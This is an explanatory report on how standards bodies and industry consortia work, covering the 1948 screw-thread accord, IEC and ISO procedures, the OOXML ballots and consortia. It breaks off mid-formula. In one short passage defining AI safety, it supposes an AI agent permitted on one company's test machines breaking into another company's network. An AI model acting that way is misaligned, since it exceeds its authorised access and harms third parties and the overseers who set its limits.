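# Standards bodies and industry consortia as ways to govern new technology, and what they can do for AI safety

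## What a technical standard is and who writes one

A technical standard is a published set of rules or specifications that a recognised group has agreed on for common and repeated use. It may specify the pitch of a screw, the size of a shipping container or the way a laboratory should test steel. Private organisations, rather than governments, write most standards. *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, by Yates and Murphy, describes the process. A committee made up mainly of engineers, many of whom work for firms with a stake in the outcome, works towards agreement on a text, which firms then adopt voluntarily. This system developed in engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. The same kinds of organisation now write rules for artificial intelligence, which has no world regulator.

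### Definition and kinds

The usual definition of a standard comes from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary better known as Guide 2. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has operated since 1947, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, publish the guide and still list it as current. Guide 2, as reproduced by the Croatian standards institute HZN, defines a standard as a document settled by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Such a document gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, to achieve the best degree of order attainable in a given setting.

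Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. It does not require unanimity, though ISO/IEC procedures require their own committees to resolve substantial objections. "Recognised body" is looser, since the definition doesn't specify who must recognise it. An older edition of the guide, ISO (1976), required the co-operation, and the consensus or general approval, of all the interests affected by the standard. The present definition includes that requirement only through the meaning of "consensus". The change hardly matters for a bolt, because the affected parties are mostly makers and buyers who can send someone to the meeting. It matters more for a standard meant to protect third parties, who may have no one there.

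People have sorted standards in many ways. Moench, who had run the US Air Force's international standardisation work, repeated one list with eight entries in his thesis, *Standardization and the United States* (1959), and remarked that such lists could go on almost indefinitely. Four kinds of standard are enough for this report.

A compatibility standard lets products work together. Negotiations at ISO in the 1960s and 1970s set standard sizes for shipping containers so that trucks, trains and ships could all carry them, as Eastwood recounts in *Engineering standards have long supported the world economy. But future challenges abound*. A firm that builds containers to different dimensions mostly hurts itself.

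A safety or quality standard limits harm or sets a minimum level of performance. Standards writers usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, a definition that WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary* repeats for makers of woodworking machinery. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before an engineer can set a numerical limit, and the person who bears the risk may be neither the buyer nor the seller.

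A measurement standard fixes a unit or a method of testing, and other kinds of standard depend on it. According to MIT News, Americans were still using 25 basic units of length in 1901, when the United States set up its National Bureau of Standards. The American and British inches also differed, by four millionths of an inch according to *The Turn of the Screw*, a 1948 article in Time, until the two sides split the difference.

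A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible for what, which records it keeps, and how it finds and corrects mistakes. The best known is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. A factory can fully comply with ISO 9001 and still make a bolt that does not fit, because the standard does not specify the bolt.

### How a standard comes to prevail

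A technology can become a standard because it wins the market, a committee agrees on it, or a government requires it. In an interview with MIT News, Yates places government regulation at one end of a continuum and market forces at the other, with voluntary standards bodies in between.

Markets do not always settle on one standard. In 1933 an American company began making screws with a cross-shaped recess that H. F. Phillips held the rights to, and a competitor soon introduced a slightly different one. The armed forces began trying to settle on one design in 1938, but industry gave them little support, and Moench reports that the effort took two decades. Meanwhile, each company was spending $50,000 a year on the paperwork alone for duplicate varieties, by an estimate he calls conservative.

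A committee can avoid that waste, but the people who attend have the most say over the text. Around 1900, critics accused an American committee on iron and steel of favouring steelmakers over the railways that bought their rails. Its chairman, William Webster, replied that he had added manufacturers to help get the specifications into use, and that the engineers from outside manufacturing had been too busy to attend. The American Society for Testing Materials, which came out of the same group in 1902, ruled that producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined. Yates and Murphy treat this balance as one of the basic principles of the voluntary system.

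Governments often give legal force to standards that engineers have already written. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific and engineering society in Philadelphia, investigated why steam boilers on riverboats kept exploding. It published boiler standards in 1836, but they became legal regulations only in 1852. In the 1920s, each American state had its own legal requirements for factory safety, which was a nuisance to firms that sold across state lines. Many states then adopted the standards of a private body, the American Engineering Standards Committee. This arrangement suited officials because, in Eastwood's summary of Yates's argument, private organisations did the hard work of negotiation and governments could enforce the result afterwards if they wished.

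Calling a standard "voluntary" means that no law obliges anyone to follow it. Standards and regulations can have identical content, and HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* groups both under the term "normative document". The pressure to follow a voluntary standard can still be very strong. A firm that ignores one may have trouble staying in business, because a large customer may write the standard into every purchase contract or an insurer may refuse to cover the firm.

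### Who writes standards and who checks them

A formal standards body, such as ISO, the IEC or the British Standards Institution, writes standards in open committees under published consensus rules. Membership is usually through national institutes. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) distinguishes ISO's standards from those of other groups, which compete with ISO. It grants that the other groups' standards may be valid for their purpose, although they do not follow the same disciplines.

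A consortium is a group of firms or other organisations that join by agreement, usually for a fee, to write specifications for a defined purpose. One example is the World Wide Web Consortium, which Tim Berners-Lee set up in 1994 with the backing of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yates worries that the newer bodies, including corporate consortia, work faster by giving up balance, so that producers' needs tend to come before users' needs.

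An open-source foundation is a non-profit that holds the money, trade marks and sometimes copyrights for shared software or specifications. The contributors decide the technical content. The Linux Foundation is the largest such foundation.

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make rules and punish those who break them. It can write its own technical requirements or make compliance with a private standard compulsory or advantageous.

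Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, audit and certification that provides evidence that a standard has been met. In its full form, a test laboratory measures the bolt against the standard. A certifier, independent of the manufacturer, reviews the results, may audit the factory, and issues a certificate. An accreditor checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent. The buyer can then rely on the certificate without measuring the bolt. This process requires a standard that includes something a laboratory can measure.

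### The screw thread, from 1841 to 1955

A screw thread is a spiral ridge, and two threads fit only if their ridges have nearly the same angle, spacing and profile. In Britain, Joseph Whitworth proposed a common thread in 1841, with an angle of 55 degrees and rounded ridges. In the United States, William Sellers campaigned in the 1860s for a thread with an angle of 60 degrees and flat tops. The Franklin Institute endorsed it, and the US Navy and the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it, so bolt makers who wanted their business had good reason to follow. Each country now had a common thread, but the two threads differed, which caused problems for anyone who needed British and American parts to fit together.

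The First World War exposed the mismatch between British and American screw threads. An American delegation visited France and England in 1919 without reaching an agreement, and a British mission to the United States also failed in 1926. By the Second World War, American factories were producing weapons to British designs and shipping their own equipment to Britain. A B-29 bomber had 225,000 bolts, and Time wrote that if a nut fell off, the replacement had to come from the United States. A newspaper report of March 1946, *Basic Screw Threads*, describes urgently needed equipment that stood idle for months because it lacked matching screws. Armies kept duplicate stocks in every theatre of war. One US Army engineer designed a modified Whitworth thread that American shops could cut and that fitted British parts, but as Moench points out, everyone then had to deal with three threads instead of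 two. He cites an estimate that the failure to agree cost "many tens of millions of dollars" in the war, but doesn't show how it was calculated, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

Delegations from the three countries met in New York in 1943, in London in 1944 and in Ottawa in 1945. By the first meeting, the United States had been at war for two years and most production designs were fixed. The National Bureau of Standards' *Unified Screw Thread Standards* includes officials' explanations for the delay in its record of the eventual signing. William Batt, who had been vice-chairman of the War Production Board, admitted that he was lukewarm about the idea at first. He thought the war had ended a few months too soon for an agreement, because peace removed the pressure. Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, said that attachment to long-established practice had been a greater obstacle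 than technical disagreement.

Representatives of government, industry and the standards bodies of Canada, Britain and the United States signed the accord in Washington on 18 November 1948. The British gave up their 55-degree thread angle for the American 60-degree one. The published text allows the crest of a bolt's thread to be either flat or rounded, although Time magazine had expected the Americans to give up their flat profile in return. Canadian and British speakers at the ceremony said Britain was making the greater change.

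Most of the document consists of drawings and tables, and its central rule is about error. No factory cuts a perfect thread, so the standard limits how far the pitch diameter (roughly, the diameter halfway up the ridge) may stray from the ideal:

$$\text{tolerance} = C\left(0.0015\sqrt[3]{D} + 0.0015\sqrt{L_e} + 0.015\sqrt[3]{p^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the diameter of the bolt, $L_e$ is the length over which bolt and nut engage, and $p$ is the distance from one ridge to the next, all in inches. $C$ depends on how close a fit the user needs. It is 1.000 for the middle class of bolt and 1.300 for the matching nut, whose internal threads are harder to make. For a quarter-inch bolt with 20 threads to the inch, the formula allows a variation of about 0.0037 inch. The committee drew on decades of practice and based these numbers on the accuracy that workshops were already achieving. An inspector could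 check the result with a gauge.

Manufacturers did not have to follow the accord. The three governments said they would buy products made with the new thread and expected industry to adopt it over the next few years. The British Standards Institution's industry committees agreed to a provisional standard, but only for sizes down to a quarter of an inch, because a separate British system for smaller sizes was too well established to replace. The basic dimensions were published as a British standard in 1949. Two more standards followed in 1951, and only then could firms put the agreement into effect, according to Commercial Motor's *Unified Screw Thread Adopted*. In February 1955 a minister told the House of Commons that the unified thread was one of three types in common use in Britain (Hansard, 1955), so it had not yet replaced the older ones.

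This was close to the best case for a common standard. The governments were allies, the engineers largely agreed on what they wanted, and manufacturers who switched gained customers. It still took thirty years to get from the first serious attempt to a signed agreement. Much of the delay came from existing tools and stocks, so a younger industry might move faster, at least before its own practices become fixed.

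### What "AI safety" means here

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as developers release new ones, so a standard that listed particular models would quickly go out of date.

The sections that follow use "AI safety" narrowly, to cover misuse and systems that act outside their authorised scope. Misuse means a person using a model to help carry out a cyber attack or a biological attack. As an example of the second, an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) with permission to work on one company's test machines might break into another company's network. Privacy, bias, copyright and job losses are serious subjects, and some have their own standards, but they fall outside this meaning.

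Most of the people hurt by such an attack or break-in would be neither the developer nor its customers, so any rule against these harms is a safety standard. Measurement is also harder. An inspector can check a bolt against a gauge in seconds, but someone testing a frontier model has to judge what it might do for a determined attacker, or in a situation no tester thought to set up.

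## Consensus among national committees: the IEC and ISO

ISO and the IEC use a consensus procedure that electrical engineers developed at the start of the twentieth century. *Engineering rules* (Yates and Murphy, 2019) dates the wider standards movement to the 1880s, when engineers hoped to prove themselves as a profession by writing standards that manufacturers would adopt and corporate customers would accept. A committee of engineers could produce a useful standard much sooner than the market would have, and governments were rarely willing to try.

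### The electrical congresses and the founding of the IEC

In 1861 a British scientific committee began work on units of measurement for telegraphy. From 1881, scientists and engineers met at International Electrical Congresses to agree on such units, and the arguments carried over from one congress to the next. The 1904 congress in St Louis therefore called for a permanent commission.

*Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy, 2007) describes how two groups then took up the work. Scientists from a handful of national laboratories kept refining the units and found it easier to agree without other groups present. They had finished most of the job by 1908 and never formed a lasting organisation. The engineers wanted manufacturers to take part. Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers, with American help, called a meeting of 33 delegates from 13 countries in London in June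 1906. Alexander Siemens, who ran the British arm of the German company, chaired it, and Japan's delegate was the founder of Toshiba.

The hosts had already drafted rules for the new body. An American delegate, C. O. Mailloux, thought it unwise to adopt them before everyone had studied the amendments, and suggested that a subcommittee with one member from each country review them first. The delegates agreed at once. The IEC has worked this way ever since, because a small group can usually settle a text that a full meeting can't. The IEC set up its first technical committee, on terminology, in 1911.

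Under the IEC's 1906 rules, each country had one vote, whatever its size. A country's technical societies formed its local committee, and the government appointed one only where no suitable society existed. The local committees shared the cost of the central office equally. The IEC could publish a decision as its own only if the vote was unanimous; otherwise, it published the names of the countries on each side. Charles Le Maistre, who was already secretary of Britain's general standards committee, became the first General Secretary.

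Unanimity was a demanding rule, but the circumstances made it easier to achieve. Büthe and Alshadafan point out in *The International Electrotechnical Commission* that electrical technology was new and growing fast, so a common standard opened up many profitable opportunities and closed off few. Everyone gained a lot from agreeing, and whose version they agreed on mattered much less.

### National bodies and a weak federation

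The IEC covered only electricity. Countries had also agreed on some common standards for railways, telegraphs, and weights and measures, but no international body covered industry in general, and most countries had no general national body either. British engineering societies had set up a general standards committee in 1901, and five American societies followed in 1918 with the American Engineering Standards Committee. Its rules for commercial standards divided each drafting committee among producers, consumers and general interests, and allowed no group a majority. "Consumers" meant companies that bought the product, and individual shoppers were included only much later.

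The Americans disagreed about who should set the nation's standards. The director of the National Bureau of Standards wanted his bureau to do it, with the committee as its adviser. The committee's chairman, a Harvard professor named Comfort Adams, wanted to admit trade associations and even individual firms to the committee. When Adams estimated that this would bring it to about a thousand members, a colleague replied that such a body could never reach any conclusions.

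Adams won, partly because of money. The committee asked the Carnegie Corporation for a grant in 1921, and the foundation replied that industry should do the work. The committee's secretary, Paul Agnew, returned from Europe and reported that national bodies there lived on dues from firms and trade associations. Industry has paid much of the cost ever since, and has taken part in the decisions in return.

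In 1926 the national bodies formed the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations, or ISA. Le Maistre had proposed an ambitious federation that would publish standards in English and French, and in both inches and metric units. The Americans wanted only a place to exchange national standards, and they got the draft constitution changed to reflect that. Even so, the countries that measured in inches never fully took part, and ISA ended up with separate committees for inch and metric screw threads. The United States joined on 16 October 1929, less than two weeks before the stock market crash, and the collapse of world trade then left ISA with little to do. It still settled a common ratio between the inch and the millimetre, the position of the soundtrack on cinema film, and the paper sizes that include A4.

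### From the wartime committee to ISO

By early 1941 ISA had stopped work and left its files in Switzerland, and the IEC was dormant too. In 1943 Percy Good, the director of the British Standards Institution, was in the United States for talks on screw threads when he suggested a joint committee of the Allied standards bodies. It opened in July 1944 as the United Nations Standards Coordinating Committee ("United Nations" was then the Allies' name for themselves), with a two-year term and no power to issue standards. It came too late for the war; in May 1945, when the fighting in Europe was over, the American body had only just approved its first joint projects, which included shellac and textile testing. The committee was more useful for planning a peacetime successor. The American leaders did not want to revive ISA because enemy countries had been members.

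Delegates from eleven countries met in New York in October 1945 to discuss a constitution. The organisers proposed admitting only national standards bodies. Harold Osborne, the American chairman, objected repeatedly that this would exclude developing countries without one. The IEC had avoided the same problem in 1906, but the delegates kept the restriction.

The delegates argued hardest over whether the new organisation should set international standards at all. Good insisted that only national bodies could do that, and that a standard needed unanimous support to be called international. His motive became clearer when a Chinese delegate raised the choice between metric and British measures, and Good said Britain would not take part in any discussion of it. The delegates compromised by adopting the IEC's structure, in which national bodies ran the secretariats of the technical committees.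 This let everyone go on saying that national bodies made the standards. Later drafts allowed the organisation to recommend international standards as long as no member body dissented, and dropped "Coordinating" from its name.

Further meetings followed in Paris and, in October 1946, in London. The Soviet delegation wanted Russian to have the same standing as English and French. The others accepted it as an official language on condition that the Soviet member did the translating. ISA's pre-war secretary, Huber-Ruf, claimed that he still held the post and should become director of the new organisation. The delegates in London rejected his claim, so they dropped ISA as a co-sponsor and opened a new meeting without it. Geneva was chosen over Montreal as the seat by a single vote.

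ISO needed 15 national bodies to ratify its constitution. In New York, the American Society for Testing Materials asked for more time to study it. Agnew, who had attended all three conferences, argued that it was hard enough to get 25 countries to agree on anything, and that the delegates had to overlook minor points to win the important ones. The American national body ratified first, on 22 November 1946, and told the others that it would ask for changes later. By April 1947 more than 15 bodies had ratified, and ISO called its first official meeting for June.

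### How a draft becomes a standard

ISO and the IEC remain separate organisations, but since 2026 they have followed a single set of procedures for technical work, set out in their joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). Each country has one member, called a national body, in each organisation. For each technical committee, a national body chooses to be a participating member, which must vote and contribute; an observer, which may comment; or neither. A participating member that fails to vote on a draft gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks.

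Each country usually settles its position through a mirror committee, a domestic group that follows one international committee. ISO expects its members to circulate a draft to as many national stakeholders as possible and to base their vote on the comments, but how well they do this varies by country.

Each committee has a secretariat provided by one national body. The secretariat prepares the drafts, handles the comments and nominates the chair, who may come from another country. The secretariat and the chair must both set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. Experts write the text in smaller working groups, where those appointed by a national body speak for themselves.

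A new standard goes through six stages, sometimes after a preliminary study.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a first draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment until the chair finds consensus | 8 weeks for each draft |
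| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | Up to 6 weeks |

Even if nobody objects, a project that goes through every round spends 38 weeks waiting for votes and comments, not counting drafting. A committee can save some of this time by skipping the committee stage, or by going straight from enquiry to publication when the text needs no technical changes. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though it can grant one extension of up to a year. Three years is therefore closer to a maximum than an average, and it doesn't include the time spent deciding whether to propose a standard.

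Consensus applies mainly at the committee stage, where the chair and the secretariat judge whether it has been reached. They first decide whether an objection comes from "an important part of the concerned interest", including, case by case, which interests are concerned. If the objection qualifies, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed, and the objector has no veto. When in doubt, they can treat a two-thirds vote of participating members as enough. This requirement is much weaker than the unanimity of 1906. It also gives the committee's leaders considerable discretion over whether to count the interests of people who would be affected by a standard but are not at the meeting.

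From the enquiry stage on, votes decide. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the numbers of participating members voting for and against, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ the numbers of all national bodies voting for and against. The draft passes if

$$\frac{P_+}{P_+ + P_-} \geq \frac{2}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N_-}{N_+ + N_-} \leq \frac{1}{4}$$

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against the draft without technical comments. The first condition tests support among the countries that worked on the draft, while the second lets a large enough minority of countries block it even if most of them were not on the committee.

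Little of the money spent on this work goes through the central offices in Geneva, which are funded mostly by dues from national bodies. Büthe and Alshadafan explain that the IEC has no guaranteed public funding, so it also relies on selling its standards. Both organisations keep the copyright in what their committees write. By the end of 2021 the IEC had issued 11,200 standards and similar documents, and had 725 working groups. The experts in those groups need somebody to pay for their time and travel. Hosts are not allowed to charge an attendance fee, but a firm with a product at stake can spare an engineer for three years more easily than a charity can.

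### The OOXML ballots

Office Open XML, or OOXML, is the file format Microsoft developed for its Office documents. After Ecma, an industry association, published it as a standard, it went to ISO and the IEC through an accelerated process for specifications written elsewhere. That process starts at the enquiry stage. The vote took place in the ISO and IEC joint committee on information technology, which is the parent of their committee on artificial intelligence.

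In the campaign against Office Open XML, an unsigned leaflet, *DIS 29500 "Office Open XML" Fact Sheet*, urged national bodies to vote no because ISO already had a standard for the same use, the OpenDocument format. An online petition drew more than 45,000 signatures, according to EDRi's *OOXML*, but petitioners have no vote at ISO. According to ISO's announcement in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), the five-month ballot was open to national bodies from 104 countries, 41 of them participating members.

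It closed on 2 September 2007, and the draft failed both tests. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* gives the count among participating members as 17 in favour, 15 against and 9 abstaining. With abstentions left out,

$$\frac{17}{17 + 15} = 53.1\%$$

The draft needed 22 of those 32 votes and got 17. Of the votes from all national bodies, 26% were negative, above the 25% limit, according to the ISO statement in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*.

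Microsoft described the same ballot as strong global support. Its press release, which MyBroadband quoted, counted 51 members in favour, or 74% of qualified votes, which implies about 69 votes in all, 18 of them negative. If one of the 18 had abstained, the negative share would have been 17 out of 68, exactly a quarter, and the draft would have met the second condition but still failed the first.

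The national bodies had sent 3,500 comments with their votes. Quality Digest reported that the committee's rules called for a meeting to address the comments, after which the national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. After that period ended on 29 March 2008, ISO (2008) announced that 75% of participating members' votes were now positive and that the negative share of all votes had dropped to 14%, so the draft had passed.

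The abstainers could not have produced this result alone. If all nine had switched to yes and no other vote had changed, the count would have been 26 out of 41, or 63%, which is still too low. If the same 41 members were entitled to vote in March, at least five of the 15 opponents must have dropped their opposition.

Why they did so matters for judging whether this was consensus. On a favourable reading, the procedure worked as intended, because critics raised technical objections, a meeting dealt with them, and opposition to the draft fell by almost half. But a quarter of the participating members' votes were still negative at the end. That looks like sustained opposition in the ordinary sense, although the present Directives expressly exclude that idea from formal ballots, where only the two fractions count.

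Opponents also complained that companies had packed some of the national committees to swing their countries' votes. The voting rule does not prevent this, because each national body casts one vote regardless of how divided its members are or how recently they joined. The rule also makes a small committee as valuable to a lobbyist as a large one, and a small committee is probably cheaper to pack.

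Several national bodies appealed, without success. Under the present rules, only a national body can appeal against a draft, and the appeal must raise a question of principle or show that the contents could harm the reputation of ISO or the IEC. The appeal goes from the technical committee to the management board and then to the organisation's council, whose decision is final. A person who loses the vote in a packed mirror committee therefore cannot appeal directly, and would have to persuade the national body to appeal against the result it had voted for. Any remedy has to come from that country's own rules on who may join a committee and how it votes.

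The 2007 result does count in the system's favour. A minority of national committees blocked Microsoft, one of the world's largest software companies, on the first ballot. Microsoft had to face thousands of objections before it could win the second.

### Who gets their way

Having a single recognised standards body for a whole field spares buyers a fight between incompatible finished products. Büthe and Alshadafan note that firms still have this fight, but earlier, while the committee is writing the standard. For their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms about who tends to win at that stage. They attribute the differences between countries to how well each country's own standards system fits the international one.

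ISO and the IEC give each country one vote and ask it for a single position early on. Where firms already settle their differences in one national body, that body can send a clear position in time and pass news back to its members. The United States has many competing standards organisations, so American firms may arrive late or divided even if they have the best technology and the largest market.

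The Americans had met this problem while deciding whether to join ISO. Their national body did not write every American standard, since groups such as the American Society for Testing Materials published their own. In November 1946 a committee studying ISO's draft constitution warned that it left unclear whether ISO could consider a society's standard that the national body had not adopted. A specification used throughout American industry could therefore have no obvious way onto ISO's agenda.

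Yates and Murphy are wary of this kind of explanation because they think political scientists put too much weight on the state and on differences between national structures. They give more credit to people such as Le Maistre and Agnew, who took part for decades and knew when to concede a point. The two views answer somewhat different questions. The persistence of such people helps explain why ISO exists, since its founders had many chances to fall out. The fit between national and international systems better explains who does well in an organisation that already exists. A survey of firms can give only limited support to that second claim, because firms may misjudge their own influence.

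The IEC also has a board whose job includes stopping any one company or country from taking over a committee. Some board seats go automatically to the national bodies that contribute the most money and staff, so the members with the most to protect help prevent such takeovers. Current and former board members told Büthe and Alshadafan that the IEC has deliberately avoided contentious public questions. ISO has taken on some of these questions, including corporate social responsibility, but it had to set up special procedures with a wider range of participants than its ordinary technical committees.

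## Industry consortia and why firms form them

An industry association submitted Office Open XML to ISO and the IEC, but many other specifications never reach a national committee. Since the mid-1980s, computing and telecommunications firms have written many of their common specifications in consortia, which they set up under rules they choose.

### What sets a consortium apart

A consortium differs from a formal standards body in who may join, who votes, who pays and how narrow the task is. The founders decide whom to admit. According to Yates and Murphy, founders have usually looked for a few organisations that share their interests, rather than a balance of producers and users. Dues are often substantial, and critics call this "pay to play" because large companies can afford them more easily than small new ones. A consortium typically works on one technical problem. Some widen their remit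 later, and others close down once their standard is in general use.

Standards bodies differ in their membership and voting rules. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) compared 59 formal and informal bodies, most of them in electronics, telecommunications and computing. In 57% of them, all the members were corporations. About a third approved standards by simple majority, 27% needed a larger majority and 13% required consensus; for the rest, the voting rule was unclear. The narrowest bodies were special interest groups, which are often small and invitation-only. A single member has likely written the specification the group works from, and the group often markets the standard as well.

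A trade association, like a consortium, collects dues from firms in one industry, but its main work is to represent them to governments and the public, though it may also write specifications. A cartel is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, whereas members of a consortium agree on a design and then compete to sell products that use it. Still, competitors who meet to discuss a design could also discuss prices. Many standards bodies are reluctant to let members settle disagreements with cash. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) links this reluctance to fear of antitrust suits, although the law gives some joint standard-setting limited protection.

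The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, is hard to classify. The computer scientists and US Defense Department managers who built the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, created the IETF in 1986 to maintain and develop the network's protocols. It has no members, dues or board of directors, and anyone can join a mailing list or register for a meeting. The chair of a working group decides, without a vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", sometimes after asking people in the room to hum for the option they prefer.

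The IETF has no rule defining rough consensus, but Simcoe explains that it implies support from well over 51% of active participants. Anyone can submit a draft to a working group, and the draft expires after six months unless it is revised. Once the group's chair declares consensus, a steering group of about twenty people, mostly long-standing participants, reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for final comments. The steering group must also approve each new working group, partly to stop people from seeking out a sympathetic one.

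The IETF is not a consortium, because it has no formal membership and charges no membership fees. It also lacks two safeguards that the formal bodies have. Its working groups do not have to answer every objection, and no rule requires a balance between producers and users. Open access does not ensure that balance, because a large firm could, in theory, fill a working group with its own employees.

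### From X/Open to the World Wide Web Consortium

Five large European computer makers, Bull, ICL, Siemens, Olivetti and Nixdorf, founded X/Open in 1984 to standardise Unix, an operating system that manufacturers were selling in different versions. Vendors continued to compete over Unix, backing two rival groups, the Open Software Foundation and Unix International, which later merged. X/Open later became part of the Open Group. Firms that dislike one consortium can start another, an option they do not have with ISO.

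Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who specialises in setting up consortia, says they began to multiply rapidly in about 1987. Yates and Murphy report that by 2002 Carl Cargill of Sun Microsystems was lamenting that consortia had taken the lead from the formal standards bodies in information technology. At the end of 2009, one public list of standards organisations in the field had 298 entries and another had more than 400.

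The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is unusual. Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the Web and did not work for a firm, founded it in 1994. Members pay dues, as in other consortia, but non-profits and very small firms pay much less. The W3C's rules call for consensus, review by members and the public, and a way to appeal. They do not require balance on working groups, but browser makers were a small minority of the membership in 2014, at four of about 400 members.

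The browser makers had another kind of power, because a web standard has no effect unless browsers implement it. Some of their representatives nevertheless felt that consensus gave the other members too much say. One of them told Yates that browser companies often ended up ignoring the resulting standards, and that they had created a separate group, WHATWG, because they felt the W3C was disregarding their concerns. In WHATWG the editor of a specification, who typically works for a browser company, decides alone, without a vote, which suggestions to accept, and keeps updating the text as browsers change. Anyone can comment for free, so outsiders can take part more easily than in the W3C, but they have less power over the result.

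### What firms found wrong with the formal bodies

According to David and Monroe (1994), the most pervasive complaint about formal standards bodies was how much time passed between giving a committee a task and publishing its result. Their paper, *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, tried to explain the delay.

An American committee on radio noise, for example, spent years voting on drafts and considering comments. In 1987 it began revising a 1981 standard for measuring the radio noise that electronic equipment gives off. Members voted on eleven drafts, at least one of which went through four versions with a ballot on each. After every vote, three people considered each reason for a "no" and each comment attached to a "yes". The new standard came out in 1991, and the next revision started immediately because some comments had missed the deadline. In that revision,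 two of 28 ballots were negative, from the Federal Communications Commission and AT&T, which thought there was too little data to support an option involving a table 40 cm high. The committee took the option out and sent it back for more work.

The process arguably worked, since the objectors had a valid point about evidence and the committee listened. But a firm with a product ready would have had to wait four years for the 1991 edition, which might not have included its preferred method.

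Firms also wanted more control. Updegrove, quoted by Yates and Murphy, says some companies felt, "rightly or wrongly", that the formal bodies were so committed to letting everyone take part that they did not meet the companies' needs directly enough. Cargill and a co-author argue that vendors often form a consortium to get a result that they could not get a formal body to agree to, and occasionally to avoid the standards process and go straight to market.

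A firm may care which design becomes the standard because it owns patents that the standard would use or has already built a product around one design. Chiao and colleagues cite an estimate that IBM spent about half a billion dollars developing standards in 2005.

### Committees, markets and a mixture of the two

Firms that disagree about a design can negotiate, or they can each launch a product and see who follows. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares these approaches in a model where all the firms benefit from coordinating but disagree about which design to choose.

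In a simplified version with invented numbers, two firms with incompatible designs have two rounds to settle on one. Each firm earns 5 if both adopt its own design, 3 if both adopt the rival's, and 0 if they never settle.

In the market, each of two firms can either commit irrevocably to its own design or wait. If only one commits, the other follows. If both commit at once, they are stuck with incompatible products. If both wait, they choose again in the next round.

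In the committee, each firm either insists on its own design or gives way. If exactly one gives way, they choose the other's design. If both insist or both give way, they have not agreed on a design, so they meet again.

Suppose the firms are alike and neither can predict the other's choice. In equilibrium, each chooses at random, with odds that make the two options equally good for the other firm. If the rival insists with probability $r$ in the last round of the committee, insisting earns $5(1-r)$ on average and giving way earns $3r$. The two are equal when $r = 5/8$, which makes the round worth $V = 1.875$ to each firm. The same calculation applies to the last round of the market, with "commit" replacing "insist" and "wait" replacing "give way".

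The two methods differ in the first round, because a clash in the committee leads to another meeting and a clash in the market is final. If $p$ is the probability that a firm commits in the market, the conditions are

$$\text{committee: } 5(1-r) + Vr = 3r + V(1-r), \quad r = \tfrac{25}{34} \approx 0.74$$

$$\text{market: } 5(1-p) = 3p + V(1-p), \quad p = \tfrac{25}{49} \approx 0.51$$

In a mixed system, a firm can commit, insist or give way in either round, and a firm that has not committed follows one that has. The last column below shows the results of solving this system in the same way.

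| | Market | Committee | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a common design after one round | 50% | 39% | 59% |
| Chance of a common design after two rounds | 61% | 68% | 74% |
| Average earnings of each firm | 2.45 | 2.70 | 2.94 |

The market is quick, but there is a 26% chance that both firms commit to different designs in the first round and stay incompatible permanently. In the committee, a firm that insists on its own design at first risks only a delay, so firms insist more often, and 61% of first meetings end without agreement. They still end up with a common design more often than in the market, because they can try again after a disagreement. In the mixture, one firm can break a deadlock by going ahead alone. Because the firms can also talk, each is less likely to commit in the first round than it would be in the market.

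Farrell and Saloner reach the same ranking in their own model. The committee is slower than the market but does better, even after they allow for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which committee members can also act alone, does better still. It more closely resembles a committee when coordination matters more relative to the conflict over whose design wins. This is a reason to let consortium members ship products before the specification is finished.

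None of the three methods is very good for the firms in this example. A firm that gave way at the start would earn 3, and if both agreed to toss a coin, each would earn 4 on average. But a coin toss ignores which design is better. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) studied a contest in which each side knows more than the others about the quality of its own proposal. Holding out can then help select the better proposal, but it delays the decision, so either the contest or an immediate random choice may give the better result. They found that a neutral participant who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better.

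The result also depends on the loser's payoff of 3. A firm gives way in the committee, or follows in the market, because using its rival's design is better than being incompatible. If it gained nothing from agreement, it would have no reason to do either.

### Shopping for a friendly forum

The committee in Farrell and Saloner's model has no particular rules, so there would be no point in having more than one. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole started from the fact that many standards bodies exist and a firm promoting a technology can choose among them. They treat a standards body as a certifier whose approval gives users information they could not easily get themselves.

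As Chiao and colleagues set out the theory, a user gains $a + b + c$ from adopting a technology. Everyone can see its basic appeal, $a$. The hidden part of its quality, $b$, becomes known only to the standards body that examines it. The last term, $c$, is the value of any concessions that the technology's owner, or sponsor, makes to users, such as free patent licences. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, $\pi(c)$. The body gives that profit a weight $\alpha$, so a higher $\alpha$ means a friendlier body, and it endorses the technology if

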